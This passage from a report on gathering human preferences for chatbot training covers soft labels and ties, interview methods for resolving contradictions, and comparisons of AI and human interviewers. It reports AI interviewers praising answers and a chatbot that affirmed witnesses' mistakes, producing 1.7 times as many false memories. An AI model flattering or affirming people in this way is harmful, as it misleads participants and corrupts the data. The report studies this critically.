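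Giving "slight" preferences less weight doesn't solve the problem by itself. A hard label with a quarter of the weight pushes the scores apart a quarter as strongly, but it keeps pushing however far apart they get.

### Do soft labels and ties improve models?

Results so far are mixed, and the most relevant test found no clear benefit. When Kaufmann and colleagues turned agreement among MultiPref's four raters into soft labels, the RewardBench 2 score rose by 0.5 points in one version and fell by 0.4 in another. Neither change was statistically significant.

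The same information helped more when they used it to rank pairs by strength of preference, raising the score by 3 points. The reward model could then match ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four ratings instead of one, so the developer would have to buy about 2.8 times as many ratings to reach the same score.

Studies of text classification also found few gains in accuracy. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), soft labels made no significant difference on posts where raters disagreed about hate speech. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared majority labels with soft labels and individual raters' labels for detecting sexism in Arabic comments, and found no clear difference in overall performance in any of 16 comparisons. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reported better results. With soft labels,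 the share of arguments with an unstated premise that a model found rose from 61% to 71%, but the researchers had also changed the training objective, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

Soft labels may also be inaccurate when they come from only a few votes. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), a study of image labelling, training on each vote in turn worked better than training on soft labels when each image had few votes. With many votes per image, the two methods performed equally well.

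Ties raise similar difficulties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary direct preference optimisation made translation and summarisation worse. Replacing the method's Bradley-Terry formula with one that allows for ties avoided this. One such formula, the Rao-Kupper model, assumes that a person is likely to pick an answer only if its score leads by a set margin. With a margin of 0.5, it predicts ties 24% of the time when the scores are equal and 11% when they are 2 points apart. In *RENEW* (2026), giving ties soft labels of 50% for each option had small and inconsistent effects, but software, not people, supplied the preferences in its simulated puzzles.

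Ties may be more useful for reducing a reward model's reliance on irrelevant features such as length. If raters judge a long answer and a short one equally good, that is evidence that length alone shouldn't earn a higher score. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses this idea to choose the ties expected to reduce that reliance most.

Many of these tests measure accuracy, which records only whether a model picked the right side, not how confident it was. If 60% of people prefer A, a model that predicts 60% and one that predicts 95% both pick A and get the same accuracy. Scoring the probabilities shows the difference. One common penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each person's actual choice. The first model's average penalty is 0.67, and the overconfident model's is 1.23.

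## Asking people about contradictions in their answers

A participant may say early in an interview that a chatbot should always tell people the truth, and ten minutes later prefer an answer that hides it. The interviewer can ask about both answers while the participant still remembers them. Her reply may show that she misspoke in one of them, or that she stands by both. The question may also push her to make her views seem more consistent for the interviewer, so its wording matters.

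### What counts as a contradiction

In a cycle, someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can represent this, because each answer would have to score above itself. In the dementia example, the majority's choices formed a cycle even though no single rater's did.

A cycle in one person's choices often has a dull explanation. Three choices among three answers can come out in eight ways, and two of those are cycles, so someone who flips a coin each time will produce a cycle 25% of the time. Someone with a definite order of preference who picks the favourite from each pair 80% of the time will still produce one fairly often:

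0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

Before asking a participant to explain a cycle, an interviewer can simply repeat the three questions and see whether it comes back.

People's stated principles can also conflict with their judgments of particular cases, as with the participant who wants the truth told but prefers the answer that hides it. Interviews reveal more of these conflicts than rating forms do, because raters seldom have to state a principle.

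People may also give different verdicts on equivalent cases. In an extreme example, one PluriHarms rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to near-identical requests about a reactor. But someone has to decide that two cases are equivalent, and the participant may see a difference the interviewer missed.

Many apparent contradictions arise because the participant left out a condition. "Always tell the truth" conflicts with hiding bad news only if she means "always" literally, and people usually state a rule with ordinary cases in mind. Some participants in the kidney interviews cared about a patient's dependents only if those dependents were young. If they had said only that dependents matter and then passed over a patient with two grown-up children, they would have seemed to contradict themselves.

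### Frank about a blood test, gentle about a poem

Suppose a participant called Marta says that an assistant "should tell people the truth plainly, even if it hurts". The interviewer shows her two cases. In the first, a man uploads blood test results that suggest diabetes, and Marta prefers the answer that tells him so in its first sentence. In the second, the same man shares a clumsy poem, the first he has ever written, and Marta prefers the answer that praises its one good line and leaves out the rest.

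"You chose the frank answer for the blood test and the gentle one for the poem," the interviewer says. "Do the two situations call for different answers, or should the assistant treat them alike?"

This question lets Marta keep both verdicts, and it doesn't suggest which one to change if she wants to change something. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked students a similar question about their investment choices. They told the students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. The economists later recommended "and" instead, because "but" hints at an error.

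Marta might give any of these replies:

| Marta's reply | What it suggests | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| "I skimmed that one. I thought the gentle answer mentioned the bad rhymes." | A mistake | Her corrected choice, with a note that she misread the original |
| "He has to do something about the blood test. Nothing depends on the poem." | A missing condition | Both choices, and the rule "be frank when the person may need to act on the information" |
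| "I did mean always. Now that I picture him reading it, I don't think so any more." | A change of mind | Both views in order, and what prompted the change |
| "He deserves the truth, and I'd hate to crush him. I can't make those fit." | A conflict of values | Both values, the choice she made and how close it was, but no general rule |

Marta may give up an earlier answer because she made a mistake or because she changed her mind. To find out which, the interviewer can ask what she was thinking when she first answered. If she misread the poem's reviews, her first choice did not reflect her view and should stay out of the training data. If she has changed her mind, her earlier statement was sincere, and the developer may want to ask her again in a few days to see whether the new view lasts.

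A new case can test the condition Marta gave. Suppose the man is about to pay a company $3,000 to print his poems. If her condition is right, she should want the assistant to be frank. If she still prefers gentleness, she may be relying on something else, such as a belief that art is personal, or she may have invented the condition to explain her choices.

A conflict of values can also come from the options offered rather than from the participant. If the interviewer asks Marta to describe a better answer, she might suggest praising the good line and then saying that the rhymes need work. That answer would satisfy both values, and the developer would learn more from it than from either of her choices.

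She might also reply that she doesn't much care how the assistant treats the poem. In that case there is nothing to reconcile, and the interviewer should record that she has no firm preference.

### Who accepts the argument against their own choice?

Most experiments that confront people with their contradictions concern gambles, because mathematics can then establish that two choices conflict. A famous example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one common version, a person draws one of 100 tickets and chooses between a safe option and a risky one, first in one problem and then in another:

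| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Problem 1, risky | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Problem 2, safe | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Problem 2, risky | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person chooses. On the first 11 tickets, the two problems are identical. According to the principle that decision theorists call independence, outcomes shared by both options shouldn't affect a choice. Someone who accepts this principle must therefore pick the safe option in both problems or the risky option in both. Yet many people choose the safe option in Problem 1 and the risky one in Problem 2.

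The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory centered on a version of the principle, first chose that way himself. After thinking it over, he changed one of his choices and concluded, "I have corrected an error." Allais thought the original pattern was reasonable, because only the safe option in Problem 1 guarantees a fortune. In his view, people who choose this way are applying an unstated condition about certainty.

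In 1974, Paul Slovic and the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 participants a hypothetical version of the problems, showed each an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. Allais's pattern was still the most common. A sample of 29 is too small to estimate reliably how many people in general would reject the principle, but the result has since been replicated with more people and real money.

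In Slovic and Tversky's second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. According to Benjamin and colleagues, they rated the argument against independence as more compelling, yet most made choices in the Allais problem that were consistent with independence. An interviewer who asked only for their opinions of the arguments would have predicted their choices badly.

### Letting people change the rule or the choice

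Marta could resolve her contradiction by changing her verdict or her principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people both options. They recruited 110 people, most of them students at Ohio State University, and first asked whether they wanted various rules to make choices for them. Under one rule, someone who picks A over B and B over C would also get A over C. This was one of six standard principles. Another six rules reversed the conclusions, so the same person would get C over A. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

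They then chose among gambles, knowing that any choice might determine their payment. Those who had accepted a standard rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The principles these people sincerely accepted did not predict their choices, which is a reason for developers to be cautious about principles extracted from interviews.

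Whenever someone broke a rule they had accepted, a screen showed the rule and the choices side by side. The person could drop the rule, change the choices, do both, or leave everything alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only independence and its reverse. The results were:

| Rule that the person had accepted and broken | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
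|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Reversed rules, laboratory | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Reversed independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict with a standard rule usually kept the rule and changed their choices. They did the opposite with most reversed rules, which suggests that they were judging the rules and not just obeying them. People who had broken the rule about A, B and C changed their choices to fit it 66% of the time, compared with 34% for those who had broken independence.

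Benjamin and colleagues suspect that this design favours the rules. A short, logical rule can be attractive on its own, and nobody showed these participants a reason to break it, whereas Slovic and Tversky had shown theirs one. The reversed rules don't correct for this, because hardly anyone would find them appealing. For the same reason, an interviewer who reads Marta's principle back to her should also remind her why she was gentle about the poem.

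The online results are more worrying, because people changed their choices to fit the reversed rule as often as to fit the real one. Some may have felt bound by a rule they had accepted. Others may have been confused or careless, since people who did worse on comprehension questions were more likely to accept the reversed rule. Either way, the fact that someone revises their choices to fit a principle is weak evidence that they endorse it.

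### Showing people two versions of the same choice

Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid swaying people with an explicit rule by showing them only their own choices. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 of them came back two to four weeks later to do it again. Many of the questions presented the same choice in different ways. For example, one question showed a gamble in two stages, and another showed the overall chance of each result.

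After the students had made all their choices, the software showed them pairs of conflicting choices and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify the difference. Students who thought the choices should match could then keep either one, or change their minds and leave the conflict in place. If their choices among some options formed a cycle, the software also let them rank those options. It went through their contradictions twice in each session.

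Among the 237 who returned, contradictions became much rarer:

| Measure | Start of first session | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting choices in equivalent cases, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Cycles, as a share of those possible | 38.1% | 5.3% |

Students resolved 46% of the conflicting pairs they saw and 73% of the cycles. As a check, roughly half of the pairs the software asked about already matched. Students changed only 1.9% of these, so being asked was not enough to make them revise. But the check can't rule out pressure to appear consistent, because changing a matching pair would have created a contradiction.

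The researchers also asked students for their reasons, and the answers resemble some of Marta's. In 46% of the cases where students revised a conflicting choice, they said they had made a mistake initially, and in 38% they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. In 57% of the cases where they kept both choices, they said the situations were different enough, and in 25% they said some options were equally good. By these figures, students thought about three in ten of all the contradictions they saw reflected a real difference between the situations, even though standard theory treats those situations as equivalent.

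One kind of contradiction did not become rarer. Some students chose differently between two later investments depending on whether the plan also included an earlier decision about a safe investment. They did this in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some people may really care about what they gave up, though their data didn't fit a simple model of that idea.

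Students who revised their answers tended to move towards riskier investments. In the researchers' statistical model, this shift comes from students making fewer errors, with no clear change in their underlying attitude to risk. That conclusion depends on the model being right, including its assumption that every departure from the standard theory is an error.

These revision rates shouldn't carry over directly to chatbot answers. A student shown two descriptions of one gamble can find the mistake by arithmetic, but Marta can't use arithmetic to decide whether a case about a poem is like one about a blood test. Equivalent cases about values are also harder to write, so unstated conditions may explain more of the contradictions.

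The closest evidence in Benjamin and colleagues' review concerns decisions about human lives. These decisions are still gambles, but they are closer to moral questions than retirement investments are. People choose differently depending on whether a risky policy is described by the lives it would save or the lives it would lose. When two studies showed people both descriptions together, the share choosing the risky policy was between the shares for the separate descriptions. In other experiments, asking people to write down their reasons before choosing removed the difference in one case and only reduced it in three others.

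### Is the revised answer better?

The philosophical case for preferring a revised answer comes from reflective equilibrium, a term that John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with principles and judgements about particular cases, and adjusts both until they fit together, without automatically favouring either. Marta might give up the gentle verdict on the poem because the principle of frankness still seems right, or limit the principle because being harsh about the poem still seems wrong.

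On this view, her revised answer is better because she has now compared the principle with the cases, after first considering each separately. Nielsen and Rehbeck use the same argument to justify treating some of their participants' original choices as mistakes.

There is also some evidence that revision brings out a stable preference. Benjamin and colleagues found that students' initial choices matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time, while their revised choices matched 72.2% of the time. If people had made their answers consistent arbitrarily each time, the revised choices should not have matched more often than the initial ones. But the gain is only about four percentage points, and more than a quarter of the revised choices still differed a few weeks later.

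The main practical objection is that people may revise their answers to appear consistent. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of recent experiments have tested whether people regard violations of choice axioms as mistakes, and both main ways of testing this involve some "education" or "preaching". The pressure to appear consistent may be stronger in a conversation, where the participant has to defend her answers to someone who remembers them. Asking about some consistent pairs of answers as well would make the questions seem less like accusations.

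More revision doesn't necessarily reflect more careful thought, either. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the independence rule 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. People who changed their choices clicked after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. The faster group may have recognised a clear mistake or found it easier to let the rule decide.

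Tiredness can have the opposite effect. In a version of the laboratory experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. A participant who says "leave them both" at the end of a long interview may be tired rather than defending a considered exception. An interviewer should probably raise only the few contradictions that would change how the chatbot behaves.

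People can sincerely revise their answers to remove a contradiction and still end up with worse ones, because checking for consistency rules out some combinations of answers but doesn't show which of the rest is best. Suppose a participant wants a chatbot to take men's chest pain seriously but to tell women with the same symptoms to relax. He could remove the contradiction by having the chatbot tell everyone to relax, which would make his answers consistent but worse. Marta could likewise become consistent by being gentle about the diabetes.

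Answers can also become more consistent without anyone mentioning a contradiction. In 1960, the psychologist William McGuire reported an experiment in which people judged how likely various statements were to be true. Some statements followed logically from others, but he scattered them through the questionnaire. When people judged the statements again a week later, their answers were more consistent. This became known as the Socratic effect, after Socrates, who taught by asking questions.

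Given McGuire's finding, participants may answer more consistently late in an interview because the earlier questions made them think, so consistency alone doesn't show that interviews measure people's original values more accurately than ratings do. An interviewer can at least collect verdicts on all the main cases before asking about principles or contradictions, so that the developer has a record of what each participant thought before the discussion.

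Keeping the original and revised answers separate also lets the developer choose the one that suits a particular purpose. Most users will read a chatbot's reply once and won't discuss it with an interviewer, so a participant's original answer may better predict how users will react. If the developer wants the chatbot to follow people's considered views, the revised answer is a better candidate, provided that the participant gives it again a few days later and applies the same reasoning to a new case.

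## Choosing an interviewer and limiting its influence on the answers

Either a person or a program could ask Marta about the blood test and the poem. A person might notice that she hesitates before answering, but in Deng and colleagues' study, an interview with a human moderator cost about five times as much as one with an AI. Both kinds of interviewer can change the views the developer wants to record.

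### How sociologists graded the interviewers

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes an open-source platform for AI interviews and reports how sociologists graded the interviews. In the main comparison, people talked about subjects such as climate change, their career or what makes life meaningful. Some talked to versions of GPT-4o, by text or voice, and others to one of four PhD students or recent PhD graduates.

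Eight doctoral students in sociology graded the transcripts without knowing which kind of interview each came from. They used a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant an average human expert and 5 the best. Each transcript got one grade relative to experts using text chat and another relative to experts interviewing in person:

| Interviewer | Grade against experts using text chat | Grade against experts in person |
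|---|---|---|
| Human, in person | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the small differences between AI voice interviews and human interviews in person could easily be chance. AI voice interviews did clearly better than human text chats, but that may only show that human interviewers do worse when they have to type. The graders read transcripts instead of hearing recordings, so they couldn't credit an interviewer for noticing a pause or a change of tone.

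In an earlier test, two sociologists graded each of 20 AI text interviews. The average grade was 2.95, and no interview got a 5. Their grades had a correlation of only 0.41, so even trained sociologists often disagree about what makes a good interview.

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared six interviews conducted by university students with five conducted by GPT-4, all using the same questions about politics. Research assistants counted an average of 64 breaches of the interviewing guidelines per human interview and 72 per AI interview, but the kinds of breaches differed. The students accounted for 75% of the cases where an interviewer suggested an answer. The AI accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear reply and 67% of the cases where an interviewer judged a reply. Its judgments were usually praise, such as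 "Your definition of politics is quite insightful".

Eleven interviews are too few to establish these proportions. The students had only a ten-minute lesson in interviewing, so experts would probably do better. A larger study, also called *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), cites work by Cuevas and co-workers in which AI interviewers collected less rich data than experts did. Both kinds of mistake could affect Marta's answers. If the interviewer suggests that art is personal, she may adopt a reason she didn't have. If it praises her frankness about the blood test, she may feel awkward about being gentle with the poem.

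### Candour and consistency

People often answer questions more honestly on a screen than when speaking to a person. In 2008, the survey researchers Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau asked University of Maryland graduates about topics such as poor grades and compared their answers with university records. They admitted more and answered more accurately on a web form than to a telephone interviewer.

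A chatbot that converses is less anonymous than a form, so this advantage may not fully carry over. Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and some of those who preferred an AI interviewer said it didn't judge them. That suggests people felt comfortable, but the researchers had no records to check whether they answered more truthfully.

Speaking and typing also suit different people. In a 2026 study, Wuttke and colleagues interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration, randomly assigning them to voice, text chat or a choice between the two. Those who finished rated the AI interview at least as highly as the standard survey, whichever mode they used. But completion rates differed between the groups, and people who disliked the interview may have been more likely to quit.

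Human interviewers also differ from one another, which makes a sample less informative. If n people take part, each interviewer sees m of them, and a share ρ of the variation in answers comes from who asked the questions, the sample is worth only:

Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 20 interviewers see 50 people each and ρ is 0.02. The 1,000 interviews then give about as much precision as 505 would if interviewers did not affect the answers.

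Using one AI interviewer for everyone removes this variation, but it also hides any bias that all the interviews share. If the AI praises every frank answer, all 1,000 participants will feel the same slight pressure, and the developer will have no other interviews to compare theirs with. The developer could randomly assign participants to two or three AI interviewers that use different models and instructions, and see whether the participants' answers differ between groups.

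An AI interviewer's behaviour can also change when the developer updates the model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the German study, Wuttke and colleagues tried it with the instructions they had written for GPT-4o. GPT-5 strayed from the topic and asked too many follow-up questions, so they kept GPT-4o. Newer models may interview better with instructions written for them, but a developer who switches models halfway through a project should expect transcripts from before and after the switch to differ.

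### Anthropic's interviews with Claude users

The clearest advantage of AI interviewers is scale. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that helps researchers plan a study, conducts 10- to 15-minute interviews and helps analyse them. The company tested it on 1,250 professionals and published the transcripts with their consent. Almost 98% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7.

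At the launch, Anthropic also invited Claude users to be interviewed about their hopes for AI. The company's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on 80,508 interviews completed in one week, in 70 languages and 159 countries. At ten minutes each, these interviews would have taken one person more than 13,000 hours. Claude asked everyone the same main questions and adapted its follow-ups to their replies.

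Many people first said that they wanted AI to make them more productive. Claude then asked what that would enable for them, and other priorities emerged, such as spending more time with family. Anthropic treats these as the hopes behind the first answers, which is probably right for many people. But someone who has just said "faster e-mail" can hardly answer Claude's question without naming something beyond e-mail. Asking a random half of participants a more neutral follow-up, such as "Can you tell me more?", would have shown how many people mentioned their families without being asked what productivity would enable.

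The choice of participants and interviewer may also have affected the answers. Active Claude users are likely to be keener on AI than other people, and the interview asked about their hopes before their fears. In the first study, Anthropic acknowledged that people might answer differently because an AI was asking them about AI. It also found that 65% of interviewees described AI's main role as working with them on tasks instead of doing the tasks for them, but only 47% of tasks in a separate sample of Claude conversations fitted that description. The samples contained different people, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone described their own habits wrongly.

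In March, Anthropic said its next Interviewer study would examine Claude's effects on people's wellbeing. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, covers about 2,000 users and is probably that study. It found that wellbeing was generally more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

Anthropic says the interviews influence its models, but not exactly how. When it launched the tool, it said the conversations could help improve Claude's character and training. In March it said knowing what people want from AI "informs how we build Claude". According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour and new evaluations. Anthropic also says it will use responses from the December 2025 interviews to improve its models, and its privacy policy for interview studies permits their use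 in model training.

None of these statements mentions a model that Anthropic trained on the transcripts or a change in Claude's behaviour that resulted from them. The interviews are also hard to compare with pairwise ratings. The interviewer asked people about their hopes and fears for AI, which could help a developer choose principles, but didn't ask them which of two answers about a father's dementia was better.

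### Opinions before and after an AI interview

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested whether AI interviews change people's opinions. *Public Opinion Quarterly* published the study in 2026. In December 2024, the researchers asked 2,243 American adults whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. They randomly assigned people to five groups:

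- The first group answered each question on a seven-point scale.
- The second did the same and then answered a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- The third answered on the scale and then talked to an AI interviewer, which had instructions to ask no more than three follow-up questions.
- The fourth talked to the AI first and then answered on the scale.
- The fifth only talked to the AI.

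All but the fifth group answered the scale questions again at the end of the survey, after some questions about their personality and politics.

People interviewed by the AI wrote more than twice as many words as those who answered the fixed question, and gave an average of 0.75 more reasons about immigration and 0.63 more about tariffs. The survey took a median of 14.5 minutes for people who talked to the AI first, compared with less than 7 for those who only used the scale. Satisfaction was 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale in the AI groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

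The follow-ups also changed some answers. This table compares people who answered on the scale and then explained themselves with people who only used the scale, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Effect | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who changed their answer, fixed question | 6 in 100 (2 to 11) | 3 in 100 (−1 to 7) |
| Extra people who changed their answer, AI interview | 13 in 100 (9 to 18) | 8 in 100 (4 to 11) |
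| Movement towards the extremes, fixed question | 0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) |
| Movement towards the extremes, AI interview | 0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) | 0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

The last two rows are in scale points. A movement of 0.064 would result if about six people in 100 moved one step outwards, for instance from "agree" to "strongly agree", and nobody else moved.

AI interviews therefore polarised opinions very slightly, but the AI may not have caused much of this. On immigration, a single fixed question moved people almost as far towards the extremes, though that result could be due to chance. The AI interview more clearly increased how often people changed their answers. Its instructions may have encouraged this, because they included finding out whether people were open to counter-arguments that might change their thinking. Austin and colleagues cite a 2025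 study by Blumenau, which suggests that giving reasons has limited effects on political attitudes in some settings.

Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a summary for the public, concentrates on polarisation. But people who talked to the AI before using the scale were 0.35 points more supportive of letting immigrants stay than the other groups (interval 0.13 to 0.57). There was no such effect for tariffs. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because only this group read an introduction asking them to summarise their views now that they had "thought it through".

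People gave their second answers in the same sitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the changes lasted. It also can't show which answer was better, because someone who moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" may have talked themselves into a firmer view or may have noticed that their view was firm all along.

### Leading questions and flattery

The interviewer in that experiment was trying to be neutral, but an AI that asks leading questions and agrees with the replies can have a much larger effect. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime. Some then answered questions about it, five of which were misleading. Those questioned by a chatbot that affirmed their mistakes formed 1.7 times as many false memories as those who answered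 on a form, and over three times as many as a control group. The chatbot group's number of false memories had not fallen a week later.

The form contained the same misleading questions, so the extra false memories probably came from the chatbot's replies. Developers should therefore worry about what an interviewer says after an answer as well as how it words the question. People may resist suggestions about their values more than suggestions about a video they have seen once, but a developer would find it harder to detect the effect of those suggestions. The researchers could check memories against the video, but there is no record of what Marta valued before the interview.

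### Do people know why they prefer something?

Even a neutral interviewer may collect reasons that people have invented. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it.

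In 2014, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks objected that the interviewer had asked about the wrong cause. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and favoured the last pair they examined, so the cause was the order. Their criticism of the denials is fair, but the experiment still gives reason for caution about ratings. Broukhim and colleagues found that people gave slightly higher scores to whichever chatbot answer came second, and a rater affected by this would probably attribute her choice to the answer's tone or detail.

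Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched outsiders' guesses. They concluded that people often explain themselves with common-sense theories about cause and effect. Such an explanation can be correct, but a developer might have guessed most of it without interviewing that particular participant.

People will also defend moral positions they never took. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden how far they agreed with various moral statements. A trick clipboard then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that people appeared to have taken the opposite side. When the researchers asked them to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed positions, and many argued for it fluently. These people were discussing moral questions such as government surveillance, whereas Wu's raters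 forgot which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen.

In 2018, Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and others reported that such false feedback could change political attitudes for at least a week. The change was considerably larger in people who had argued for the false position than in those who had only confirmed it. This is a particular danger in interviews because good practice includes restating a participant's answer to check its meaning. If an AI wrongly tells Marta that she wanted the assistant to be frank about the poem, she may accept the mistake, defend it and come to believe it. Showing her exact words on screen would be safer than paraphrasing them.

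### When giving reasons changes the judgement

Asking for reasons may also make people's judgements worse. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the American magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from very good to very bad. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler suggested that these students focused on features that were easy to put into words and adjusted their ratings to match.

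Someone who disagrees with an expert about jam isn't necessarily mistaken, because tastes differ. A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by using people's own satisfaction as the standard. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later than students who hadn't.

The effect seems to depend on the task. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. Choosing between answers about dementia involves both kinds of judgement, because a reader notices at once whether an answer sounds kind but has to think about whether its advice would work with a nine-year-old.

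Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the main defence of verbal reports in 1980, and later in their book *Protocol Analysis*. They argued that people can accurately report what they are thinking during a task, or were thinking a moment earlier. Reports become unreliable when an interviewer asks for causes that people never noticed, or for a summary of how they usually decide. On this view, the shoppers could have reported what they were thinking as they handled each pair, but not why the last pair seemed best.

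In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants to test whether verbal reports change performance. Thinking aloud made people slower but had almost no effect on how well they did, with a correlation of −0.03. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved performance on average. Many of these tasks had right answers, so the result is weaker evidence about values, but it supports the usual order of a cognitive interview, in which participants think aloud until they choose and explain themselves only afterwards.

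A skilled interviewer may also help people remember a choice. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with swapped photographs of faces, but for some of the choices an expert first guided people through a detailed description of how they had chosen. People noticed 80% of the swaps for those choices, far more than usual. The guidance may have worked by helping them remember the chosen face, so the result doesn't prove that they had found the real causes of their choice. But it suggests that "What did you look at first?" might be a better first question than "Why did you choose that one?"

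### Keeping the interviewer neutral

An AI interviewer can be instructed to be neutral, but it may not always follow the instructions. Geiecke and Jaravel told theirs never to suggest possible answers, to assume no particular view, and to ask one question at a time, but they say the models they used had difficulty following the last instruction consistently. The AI that praised a student's definition of politics had also been told not to judge whether answers were right or wrong.

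A developer could have a second model check each question for praise, suggestions and misquotations before the participant sees it, but this would slow the interview. Geiecke and Jaravel chose a single model partly because another system, which combined several models, typically took six seconds to reply. A simpler option is to fix the wording of everything except the follow-up questions, so that every answer gets the same "Thank you".

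Testing with difficult participants can reveal problems before the real interviews begin. Wuttke and colleagues had people pretend to be respondents who talked nonsense or tried to sabotage the interview, then rewrote the instructions where the AI behaved badly. In another test, the voice interviewer interrupted people who were still thinking, which would be a serious fault in an interview about a dilemma like Marta's.

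### Measuring the influence that remains

To measure an interviewer's influence, a developer needs judgements from before and after the interview, and a control group that isn't interviewed. Suppose participants choose the frank answer 60% of the time before the interview and 68% afterwards, while a control group that spends the same time on an unrelated questionnaire goes from 60% to 63%. The best estimate of the interview's effect is then 5 percentage points, because the other 3 would probably have appeared without it.

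A study needs more people to detect a smaller effect. If each person judges one pair, it needs nearly 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 65%, and about 350 per group for a difference between 60% and 70%. Having each person judge several pairs would reduce these numbers, but a pilot study with 30 people could easily miss an effect that matters.

The developer should also count how many people changed their answers. If the interview leads 10 people in 100 to switch from frank to gentle and another 10 to switch the other way, the average stays the same even though a fifth of the participants changed their answers. These changes matter a great deal to a developer who wants to predict each person's choice.

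Asking for judgements before the interview can affect later answers, because people may stick to what they have already said. To check this, the developer can interview another group without asking for judgements first. If the two interviewed groups give matching answers afterwards, the earlier questions probably made little difference.

Finally, someone has to read the transcripts to check how the interviewer behaved. Austin and colleagues used a language model to check theirs, and it flagged about half of the AI interviews for breaking the instructions. In more than 95% of these, the interviewer had asked two questions at once, which is more likely to lose an answer than to bias it. A little over 60% of participants answered both parts. The model also flagged the interviewer for correcting participants in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back against their opinions in about 5%. On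 closer inspection, many of the cases flagged as pushback were harmless, such as requests for an example.

A checking model can also miss problems, so people should read a random sample of the transcripts it passed as well as those it flagged. If 5% of the passed transcripts contain a leading question or a misquotation, someone who reads 60 of them at random has a 95% chance of coming across at least one such error.

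## Turning interview transcripts into training data

At the end of her interview, Marta wants an assistant to be frank about the blood test and gentle about the poem. She has explained that people need the plain truth when they may have to act on it. The developer now needs verdicts on thousands of answers that she will never read. There are four main ways to get them from her words:

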